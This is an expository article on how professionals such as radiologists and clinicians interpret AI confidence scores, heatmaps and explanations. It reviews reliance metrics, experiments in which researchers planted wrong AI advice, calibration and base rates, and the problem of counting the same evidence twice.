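# Training professionals to interpret AI uncertainty displays and explanations

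## What AI tools show professionals and what appropriate use means

A decision aid is software that gives a professional a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Doctors use decision aids to read scans, lenders to judge loan applications and courts to estimate the risk of reoffending. Many of these programs also show an uncertainty display, which indicates how likely the output is to be wrong, or an explanation, which is anything shown to account for the output, such as a heatmap or a list of influential factors. Training professionals to interpret these additions is meant to help them accept good advice and reject bad advice more often. There is little direct evidence on whether professionals learn to do this, and much of the related evidence comes from experiments on laypeople.

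A radiologist may judge a dense patch on a mammogram to be harmless while the decision aid colours it red and labels it "malignant, 82%". To use this output well, the radiologist needs to know whether 82% means that 82 of every 100 patches with this score turn out to be cancer, or only that this patch scored higher than most. The radiologist also needs to know what the red area marks, and how often the software and radiologists each err on breasts like this one.

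Lunit sells a mammography tool that marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. Its product sheet, *INSIGHT Breast Suite* (2026), states that the score indicates the AI's confidence, not the severity of the finding. The cut-off for calling a score positive is a separate choice. *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection*, a radiology news report from AuntMinnie, describes a study of 24,543 women in which researchers counted scores of 10 and above as positive. *AI in diagnostic mammography matches radiologist accuracy* describes another study of the same software version with a cut-off of 30.44, so a score of 20 would be positive in the first study and negative in the second.

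### The displays

A probability gives how likely a condition is, or how likely the output is to be correct. It is calibrated if the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 30% of the cases scored 30% turn out positive. A score shown as a percentage is not necessarily calibrated. A range gives an interval instead of a single value. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from an ultrasound image and showed them a model's answer as a window of about two weeks. An uncertainty flag marks an output as unreliable, and sometimes replaces it. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied 259 clinicians, one group of whom saw scores from 0 to 100 for some possible diagnoses and only the message "the model defers to you" for others.

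One kind of explanation, the saliency map, is a heatmap meant to show which parts of an image influenced the model's output. Feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it, often as SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values. According to *A pipeline for developing deep learning prognostic prediction models*, a positive value means that the input raised the predicted probability and a negative value means that it lowered it. A display of similar cases puts examples from the training data next to the new case. Nicolson and colleagues used one with heatmaps on the matching regions and told clinicians to read it as "this looks like that". A written rationale gives reasons for the answer in text.

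### Appropriate reliance and the two rates that measure it

Appropriate reliance means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. One source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough against other evidence.

These definitions classify a decision by its outcome, which nobody knows when making it. A radiologist who always follows advice with a well-calibrated confidence score of 82% will overrely in about 18 cases out of 100, though following the advice may have been sensible every time. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was a sensible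 policy. The usual measures use outcomes, which are much easier to count.

The most useful of these measures come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. The user first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then answers again. Cases in which the user's first answer already matches the advice drop out, because someone who starts and ends with the AI's answer has shown nothing about reliance. Two rates remain:

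- Relative AI reliance, or the switch rate: of the cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance, or the hold rate: of the cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user held on to the first answer.

Underreliance is the gap between the switch rate and 100%, and overreliance is the gap between the hold rate and 100%. Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The study tested the effect of highlighting the words that had influenced the AI, not the effect of training. Highlighting raised the switch rate from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while the hold rate stayed about the same (71.9% without highlights, 69.5% with them).

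Estimates such as the age of a fetus need a different definition of "right" and "wrong". Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's error with the error in the clinician's first estimate. In their definition, a clinician relies on the model appropriately by moving towards its estimate when it was closer to the truth than the clinician's, and not moving towards it when it was further away.

### A hundred cases

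Suppose a professional and an AI decision aid assess the same 100 cases. Both are right in 60 and both are wrong in 10. In 20 cases only the AI is right, and in 10 only the professional is. The AI alone would get 80 right, and the professional alone would get 70. Suppose also that the professional never changes an answer the AI agrees with, so the AI's advice can affect only the 30 cases where they disagree.

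Before training, the professional switches in 12 of the 20 cases and holds in 5 of the 10, which makes 60 + 12 + 5 = 77 right. The professional then takes a course that focuses on AI failures, and afterwards switches in only 6 of the 20 and holds in 9 of the 10, which makes 60 + 6 + 9 = 75 right. Overreliance has fallen from five cases to one, and the course would look like a success in a study that reported only this. But the professional also makes six fewer good corrections, and overall accuracy falls.

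| User | Switches, of 20 | Holds, of 10 | Right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 12 | 5 | 77 |
| After the course | 6 | 9 | 75 |
| Always follows the AI | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Tells right advice from wrong better | 14 | 7 | 81 |

The course produced general scepticism, making the professional less willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Training should improve discrimination, the user's ability to tell the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones. Accuracy alone does not reveal discrimination either, since a user who follows the AI blindly scores 80, better than the professional did before or after the course. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out more generally, in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, that an intervention can raise accuracy just by making people follow more advice. Only the user in the last row does better than the AI alone.

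Whether scepticism does harm depends on who is better at the task. If the numbers were swapped, so that only the AI was right in 10 cases and only the professional in 20, the same change in the two rates would raise the score from 76 to 81. It also depends on how much damage each kind of error does. The course removed four errors of overreliance and added six of underreliance, so it would still be worth having if an error of overreliance did more than one and a half times as much damage as one of underreliance. Readers need both rates to work this out for their own clinic or office.

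*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection theory to separate two things that affect these rates: discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and response bias, the general tendency to accept or reject advice. Discrimination, written d′, is the rate at which the user follows right advice minus the rate at which the user follows wrong advice, after each is converted to a position on the standard bell curve. Before the course, the professional followed right advice 60% of the time and wrong advice 50% of the time, which gives a d′ of 0.25. After it, the rates were 30% and 10%, which gives a d′ of 0.76.

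So the professional did learn something about which advice to doubt, but became so inclined to reject advice that accuracy still fell. If the professional had held in 8 of the 10 cases instead of 9, the score would have been 74 and d′ about 0.32, which is almost pure scepticism. Because a single case separates these two diagnoses, a real study needs far more than 30 disagreements to tell them apart.

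Actual users seem more sceptical of AI than one might expect. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, some by dermatologists and endoscopists and many by laypeople. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. The analysis did not compare trained with untrained users, but a course that taught only caution would push people like these to rely on the AI less, even when it is more accurate than they are.

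Single summary scores can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet users overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against reading the gain as better discrimination. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off in which explanations that included examples raised the switch rate but lowered the hold rate. To show that training improved discrimination, a study has to report both rates.

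Schoeffer and colleagues object to the method on practical grounds because in much real work nobody records a first answer before the advice appears, and people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. The alternative is to count how often users follow right and wrong advice over all cases, including those where they would have agreed anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which tested novices, and found that ten used this broader count and ten used the switch and hold rates. The broader count is easier to collect but much less sensitive. In the hundred cases, the professional follows right advice in 72 of 80 cases before the course and 66 of 80 after it, a fall from 90% to about 83%, while the switch rate halves.

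### What counts as training

Studies use the word "training" for several different things. Instruction tells users about the decision aid through lessons, tutorials or written rules. Practice with feedback means that users work through cases with the AI's advice and then learn the right answer. Exposure to errors means deliberately showing users cases on which the AI fails. Probability teaching covers what a percentage or range means and how that meaning depends on how common the condition is. Any of these can be part of onboarding, the training users get before they start using a particular decision aid.

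Exposure to errors and practice with feedback will probably affect the two rates differently. Exposure to errors seems most likely to make people sceptical. Practice with feedback could teach people to recognise when the AI is wrong, but only if its errors follow a pattern they can detect. Schemmer and colleagues note that when the errors are random, the best policy is to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI.

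Many experiments also include a little training without testing its effect. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, gave every participant two practice reviews with feedback, so their results cannot be used to measure the effect of that practice.

### Why trust, satisfaction and quiz scores are poor substitutes

The easiest way to evaluate a course is to ask participants whether they trust the tool and liked what they saw, and to quiz them about it. None of this measures reliance, which is a behavior.

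Trust is an attitude, and people may follow advice they distrust or reject advice they trust. In an example from Schemmer and colleagues, a client may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that the advice is the best option available. In their experiment, average trust ratings were nearly identical with and without highlighted words (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale), although the switch rates differed by nine percentage points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's stated reliance on an AI accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Even if stated reliance had matched behaviour perfectly, it would have shown only how often people followed the advice, not whether they followed it when it was right.

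Users' satisfaction with an explanation is also a poor measure of whether it helps them. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that clinicians tend to rate heatmaps favourably in questionnaires. But in one of the more rigorous experiments it describes, 35 neurosurgeons were right in 87.7% of cases with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map added. Ratings do sometimes match performance. In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, the clinicians who found the explanations helpful were also the ones whose estimates improved, but with only ten participants, the study is weak support for using a questionnaire instead of measuring behaviour.

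Quizzes test knowledge, which a user may have but fail to apply. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) observes that knowing that language models make things up is different from catching a fabrication in one's own work under time pressure. Peh and colleagues, who are developing their own test of AI use, cite a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of which measured performance. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians could not continue until they confirmed that they understood what it meant for the model to withhold a prediction. When the model then withheld one, they missed 18% more diagnoses than clinicians working without AI.

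## How professionals respond to explanations and confidence scores without training

Researchers began to call for training after experiments in which professionals followed wrong advice from an AI, often when the advice came with an explanation. Participants in these experiments got at most a short introduction to the software, so the results show how professionals use AI displays without training.

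The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an early experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from a normal breast to a finding highly suggestive of cancer. They believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings. To make the product seem credible, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly from 82.3% to 45.5%. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

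Dratsch proposed several remedies, according to the Radiological Society of North America, including showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons. Later experimenters mostly changed the display and left out the teaching.

### A biased model with heatmaps

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The medical news site MDedge reports that 231 of them saw AI predictions alone and 226 saw predictions with explanations. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was contributing to it.

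Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models. One model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and its heatmap highlighted body fat, as a co-author explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). A clinician who knew how to read the heatmap could have seen that the prediction was based on irrelevant tissue.

Heatmaps seem to have helped few clinicians catch biased AI predictions. Clinicians working without AI were right 73% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, to 61.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it only to 63.9%. That improvement was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. With an unbiased model and explanations, accuracy was 4.4 points higher than without AI, so the clinicians could benefit from good advice.

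About two thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so they had little reason to check a heatmap for signs of bias. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, pointed out in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that this works only if clinicians understand the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

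### Explanations that make advice more persuasive

In a 2024 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool. The researchers told them that the tool performed about as well as experts, and gave them a tutorial and a practice case. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, and each piece of advice came with a stated confidence between 65% and 94%.

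The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see one of two kinds of explanation. A local explanation drew boxes around the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the advice. A global explanation showed a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, which did not differ significantly.

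Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that, when the advice was correct, the boxes improved accuracy by making physicians accept it with less checking rather than by helping them judge it. Every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

When the advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. The researchers had chosen the confidence figures at random, so a high figure did not mean that the advice was more likely to be right, and even a perfectly trained physician could not have used the figures to pick out the errors.

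*Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) did include a condition without explanations. Its 85 participants were mainly doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each assessed 80 images, 20 in each of four conditions: AI advice alone, advice with a saliency map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. For each image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. The advice was right 70% of the time.

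The researchers told participants that the suggested finding was not necessarily the only or most important one in the image. They also said that each condition used a different AI model, so that people wouldn't carry their opinion of one display over to the next. In fact, all four conditions used the same image classifier. The order of the conditions was random, and the best-performing fifth earned double pay.

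Written explanations led to significant overreliance. Adding a saliency map to the text reduced it, and the combination was the most useful display. One likely reason for the overreliance is that the software had learned from real radiology reports and wrote each explanation to fit the finding the model had already predicted. A wrong prediction could therefore come with a justification that sounded like a radiologist's.

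Three radiologists also rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. In one case the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its otherwise accurate explanation misled participants into agreeing. In another the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanation helped participants notice the error. When the advice was right, poor explanations did harm by making participants doubt it. Participants evidently paid attention to the quality of the explanations, but this helped them only when good explanations accompanied correct advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice.

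### Differences between individuals

Professionals can react in opposite ways to the same display, and an average may not show this. The later study of fetal age by Nicolson and colleagues shows these differences because each of the ten clinicians assessed 65 images at every stage, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with explanations as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanations, though the second improvement was not statistically significant.

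One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards. Another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time at both stages. Some clinicians became more accurate with explanations and others became less accurate. Nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, including age, clinical experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would improve and who would get worse. If this holds more widely, a hospital could not use seniority to decide who needs training, and a course that gave everybody the same message would lead some people to make worse decisions.

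A warning against overreliance would have been the wrong message for most of these clinicians. The model's average error was 9.4 days, well below theirs even at the last stage, and with explanations they underrelied on the model about twice as often as they overrelied on it. They may have relied on it more than they would at work, though, because they had to judge fetal age by eye, while sonographers normally calculate it from measurements.

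### A mammography study in which heatmaps helped

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan found a much larger benefit from heatmaps in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (*European Radiology*, 2026). AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the design. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms under three conditions, at least a month apart: first alone, then with an AI recommendation, and finally with a recommendation and a heatmap. The researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one BI-RADS-like category without telling the radiologists.

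In half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the recommendation before deciding. They followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. In the other half, they gave their own rating first, then changed a correct rating towards the wrong advice in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%) without heatmaps and in 31 of 180 (17.2%) with them.

Overreliance, as Schemmer and colleagues measure it, is probably higher than the last two figures, because the 180 readings seem to include some in which the radiologist's first rating was already wrong.

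The effect also looks smaller in the researchers' statistical model, which gives an odds ratio of 0.56 for cases in which the advice came first. Starting from 36.1%, this corresponds to a rate of roughly 24%, a reduction of a third rather than a half.

General scepticism does not seem to explain the result. On the cases the researchers had not altered, accuracy was 86.2% when the radiologists worked alone and 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, so they still benefited from the advice. Even with the heatmaps, about one in six altered cases misled them. Pesapane and colleagues suggest that some radiologists misread the heatmaps, and they recommend structured training on how AI fails, built around cases where the radiologist and the AI disagree.

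### Why the results conflict

Jabbour and colleagues found almost no benefit from heatmaps when the advice was wrong, while the Milan group found a large one. A third experiment helps narrow down the reasons because, like the Milan study, it used mammograms, radiologists and planted errors, but it found no benefit. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists rate 15 pairs of mammogram images. Each breast had a suggested rating, and eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, mostly by one category. The researchers told the radiologists that a real AI was helping them.

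Some radiologists saw no explanation, some could open a heatmap, and some could open both a heatmap and a chart of the factors behind the AI's suggestion. Errors did not differ significantly between these groups. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. They opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where one was available.

| Experiment | How the errors arose | Where the heatmaps came from | Comparison | Effect of heatmaps when advice was wrong |
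|---|---|---|---|---|
| 457 clinicians, respiratory failure | Models with a systematic bias | Reflected the bias | Separate groups | No significant improvement |
| 92 radiologists, mammograms | Researchers chose wrong ratings | A radiologist drew them | Separate groups | No significant difference |
| 6 radiologists, mammograms | Researchers shifted real AI ratings | Software computed them | Same readers, heatmaps last | Errors fell by about half |

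Expertise affects how often people follow wrong advice, but it does not explain who benefits from heatmaps. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, trainee radiologists chose the right next step in 84.0% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong, and accuracy suffered mainly among those early in their training. With heatmaps, the Milan radiologists were specialists in the task and the hospital clinicians were not specialists in reading X-rays, but the least experienced radiologists in Milan improved the most, from 41.7% to 20.0%. The 92 radiologists did not improve at all, though more than half of them read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

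The order of the conditions is a more serious concern. In Milan, the radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, after they had read the mammograms twice and worked with the AI once. They may have remembered some cases or become better at working with the AI. The two experiments with separate groups avoid this problem. Repetition does not always help, though. The 35 neurosurgeons in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* also saw the heatmaps last, and their accuracy barely changed, but that comparison covered all cases and could have missed an improvement limited to those where the AI's advice was wrong.

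The way the researchers planted the errors may matter even more. The Milan heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a common method that computes a saliency map from the model's internal activity. It is unclear whether the researchers altered the heatmaps as well as the ratings. If they changed only the rating on the screen, a radiologist might have seen "probably benign" next to a heatmap with a bright spot over a tumour, and the mismatch would have exposed the error. In ordinary use, the rating and the heatmap come from the same computation, so a mistaken model will often produce a heatmap that fits its mistake.

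The experiment with 92 radiologists offers some evidence against this explanation. A senior radiologist drew its heatmaps around the areas most likely to look diseased, which should also have exposed some of the wrong ratings, yet the heatmaps made no measurable difference. But the participants were spread over seven groups, four of them for a separate test of attitudes to AI. With only about 13 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

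Order and mismatched heatmaps both seem more plausible causes than expertise, and both may have contributed. The Milan study had six readers and a 30% error rate, so its result is weak evidence that heatmaps would protect radiologists from a real AI's errors.

### Lack of skill or lack of information

Professionals may have failed in these experiments because they lacked the skill to use the information in the displays, or because the displays contained too little information about whether the advice was right. Training could help only in the first case.

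Suppose an AI is wrong in 30 of 100 cases, and a well-trained radiologist rejects its answer whenever the heatmap highlights something irrelevant. If this happens in 60% of the wrong cases and 10% of the right ones, the radiologist rejects 18 wrong answers and 7 right ones, so 72% of the rejected answers are wrong. Now suppose a second AI has the same error rate, but its heatmaps highlight something irrelevant in 60% of both the wrong and the right cases. The radiologist then rejects 18 wrong answers and 42 right ones, so 30% of the rejected answers are wrong, the same as the AI's overall error rate. Teaching radiologists to look for odd heatmaps would help them tell wrong answers from right ones with the first AI, but would only make them more sceptical of all the second AI's answers.

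The experiment with the biased models is the best evidence for a lack of skill. A heatmap highlighting body fat was a usable clue to a problem that most participants did not know existed. The same group's later study of 259 clinicians, since revised as *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, offers a further hint. When the model withheld a prediction, clinicians who had never used a decision aid at work failed to treat a condition 13 percentage points more often than clinicians working without AI. Among those who had used one, the difference was 2 points.

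Jabbour and colleagues suggest that experienced users may understand AI's weaknesses better, and that formal training could reduce such errors. However, the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between the groups. In the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists with more experience of AI made as many errors as the others. A video about the pitfalls of AI did not help either, but it aimed to change attitudes and did not teach radiologists to read a heatmap. Some doctors who have taken a course on AI still follow wrong advice, so a lack of skill is unlikely to be the only cause.

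Other results suggest that the scores and explanations lacked information professionals needed. The confidence scores in the chest X-ray experiment were random, so physicians could not use them to tell which advice to doubt. The written explanations in the study by Kayser and colleagues could be accurate in their details and still support the wrong finding. Heatmaps show where the influential pixels are but not what the model detected there.

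Findings that the AI missed are especially hard to catch with an explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study in which mammogram readers found 71% of cancers overall but only 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those cancers less. If a display highlights only what the AI has found, it marks nothing for them to inspect in these cases. A course could teach radiologists to search the whole image regardless, but that skill is separate from interpreting the display.

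Adding information can also help professionals who haven't been trained to interpret it. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists became no more accurate with a heatmap alone, but improved when the heatmap came with a score for the model's certainty. Four radiologists are too few to settle the matter. They also found the heatmaps unintuitive, which training might have changed.

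Researchers could separate the two interpretations by randomly assigning half of a group of professionals to take a course, then showing explanations alongside the AI's advice to half of the trained and half of the untrained people. If the course improved discrimination only among those who saw explanations, the explanations must have contained information that untrained people were missing. If it helped equally with and without explanations, it taught something useful about the AI or the task, but not how to read the display. If it helped nobody, the course might have been bad. To rule that out, the researchers would first need to check whether any person or statistical model could predict the AI's errors from its explanations.

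## What a professional must learn to read a probability or uncertainty display

A confidence score can contain useful information about the AI's errors and still mislead a professional who does not know how to read it. The professional must also know how common the condition is, which patients the developers used to calibrate the score, whether the software was trained on cases like this one, and how much of the software's evidence they have already taken into account. Researchers have tested ways of teaching people about probability, but mostly without AI.

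### How common the condition is

Suppose a screening tool flags 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of people without it unflagged (its specificity). If 1% of people have the disease, a group of 1,000 includes 10 who have it and 990 who do not. The tool flags 9 of the 10 and 99 of the 990. Of the 108 people flagged, 9 (8.3%) have the disease. People often mistake the 90% for the chance that a flagged person has the disease.

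In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same tool would flag 180 of 200 ill patients and 80 of 800 healthy ones, so a flag would be right 69% of the time. A doctor who works in both places should react differently to the same flag.

A flag can be useful even when most flags are wrong. In the screening example, a flag raises the probability of disease from 1% to 8.3%, which may well justify another test. A course that taught only how often flags are wrong could make professionals sceptical of flags in general, which training should avoid.

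The professional also needs the right base rate, and it is easy to use the wrong one. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 laypeople to judge 15 images of skin spots, three of which were cancers. The introduction included an estimate that one in five Americans develops skin cancer in their lifetime. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants called 59% of the images cancer. Cao and colleagues attribute this to fear of missing a cancer, which is plausible. But lifetime risk differs from the share of cancers in a set of images. The two matched here only because the researchers chose three cancers out of 15.

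### The population behind the score

A calibrated score already accounts for the base rate in the population on which the developers calibrated it. If a score of 30% is calibrated for a doctor's own patients, lowering it because the disease is rare would count the rarity twice. The score needs correcting only when the doctor's patients differ from the patients used for calibration.

Suppose developers calibrated a tool at a hospital where 20% of patients had the disease. The tool then gives a score of 50% to a patient at a clinic where only 5% have it. Correcting the score for the clinic's lower rate is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 20% is 1 to 4, and 5% is 1 to 19.

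New odds = odds from the score × (base odds at the clinic ÷ base odds at the hospital)

New odds = 1 × (1/19 ÷ 1/4) = 4/19

Odds of 4 to 19 equal a probability of 4/23, or about 17%, so only about one in six patients at the clinic with a score of 50% has the disease.

Counting people gives the same answer. Suppose that at the hospital 20% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones get a score of 50%. If 200 of 1,000 hospital patients are ill, 40 ill and 40 healthy patients get that score, so half of them are ill. If 100 of 2,000 clinic patients are ill, then at the same rates 20 ill and 95 healthy patients get that score, so again about 17% of them (20 of 115) are ill.

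This calculation assumes that only prevalence differs between the two places. Ill patients at the clinic must receive the same spread of scores as ill patients at the hospital, and the same must hold for healthy patients. This assumption often fails, for example because the clinic sees the disease earlier, when its signs are fainter, or uses a different scanner. No formula based on prevalence can then correct the score, and somebody has to compare the tool's scores with what happened to the clinic's patients. Few doctors will do this themselves, so training should probably teach them to ask where the developers calibrated the score and whether anyone has checked it locally.

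Many scores are not calibrated for any population. Neural networks, which most image-reading tools use, tend to be overconfident. In the skin-cancer experiment, the network's average confidence on the 15 images was 88%, but it was right on only 80% of them. A statistical correction lowered its average confidence to 80%, matching its accuracy.

### Whether the model has seen cases like this one

A neural network gives a score for any image, including one unlike anything in its training data, so a high score is not always reliable. Even well-calibrated scores are accurate only on average, and individual scores can be badly wrong. The skin-cancer network called one melanoma benign with an uncorrected confidence of 94%, although 86% of the laypeople had already judged it to be cancer.

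A score of 50% can arise for two different reasons. The model may have learned from many similar cases, half of which turned out to be cancer. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. It lies in the case itself, so training the model on more images of the same kind would not remove it, though a biopsy might. The model may instead have seen few similar cases, so that its 50% is little better than a guess. This is epistemic uncertainty, and the professional should give the score less weight when it is present.

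Developers can estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a set of models trained separately on the same task. Suppose five models give a patient scores of 48%, 50%, 51%, 49% and 52%. All five scores indicate an ambiguous case. If the scores for a second patient are 5%, 90%, 20%, 70% and 65%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests that none of the models has a firm basis for its answer. A tool that displays only the average hides this difference between the patients. Another method, called dropout, needs less computing and uses a single model. The software runs the model many times on the same image, switching off a random selection of its internal units each time, and measures how much the answers vary.

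Both methods can fail on new kinds of cases, where a warning would be most useful. Models trained on the same images can make the same mistakes. If all the images came from adults, five models might agree closely about a child's X-ray and all be wrong. Disagreement is a good reason to doubt the score, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it is right. So a professional also needs to know which patients and machines the training data covered, and to notice when a case falls outside them.

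Even a simple warning can lead to errors. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its prediction than when they worked without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even when a score is calibrated for the right patients, the professional has to combine it with their own judgement, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a cloudy area on an X-ray and decides it raises the probability to 50%. The AI analyses the same X-ray and also gives 50%.

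The radiologist started at odds of 1 to 9, and the cloudy area multiplied them by nine, to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the AI had separate evidence of the same strength, the odds should go up by another factor of nine, to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the AI reacted to the same cloudy area, its score adds no new evidence, and the probability is still 50%. The right answer will often be somewhere in between, because the AI may also have detected something that the radiologist missed. If the AI analyses only the image, its score doesn't take into account a persistent cough recorded in the patient's notes, so the radiologist should count the cough in addition to the score.

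In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. For each chest condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

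The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their average performance. Radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, which helped when the AI was very confident but did harm when it was uncertain. The shift also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the performance of those who were confident. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

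An ideal reasoner would not do worse on average with more information. To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists updated their beliefs:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Here the strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. An ideal reasoner has b and d both equal to 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, which the researchers call automation neglect. If the radiologist treats the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray, they count some of the evidence twice. The best-fitting model included both errors.

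According to the paper's mathematical analysis, radiologists who only underweighted the AI would still benefit from it, though less than they could. Double counting, however, can make them worse off than they would be without AI. A course that only urged radiologists to trust the AI more would address the underweighting but might make the double counting worse.

All the radiologists had some training in the tool. A video and written instructions explained how the AI was developed, how well it performed on different conditions and how it compared with radiologists. They also saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could start. They even knew that the AI used only the X-ray, which was the fact they needed to work out that its evidence overlapped with theirs.

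Since every participant had this training, the experiment cannot show whether it helped. It does show that professionals can learn the basic facts about a tool and still combine its scores badly with their own judgement. Distrust does not seem to explain this, as only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or had mistaken beliefs about the AI. The answer matters for training, because poor reasoning calls for lessons in probability, while mistaken beliefs call for better information about the tool.

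The researchers also worked out which cases a hospital should give to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist with AI. Given the errors radiologists made, most cases should go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's information with their own, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. A course that corrected these errors could therefore be valuable, but the researchers did not test one.

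*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found automation neglect: participants underweighted the AI's recommendations even though the AI was often more accurate than they were.

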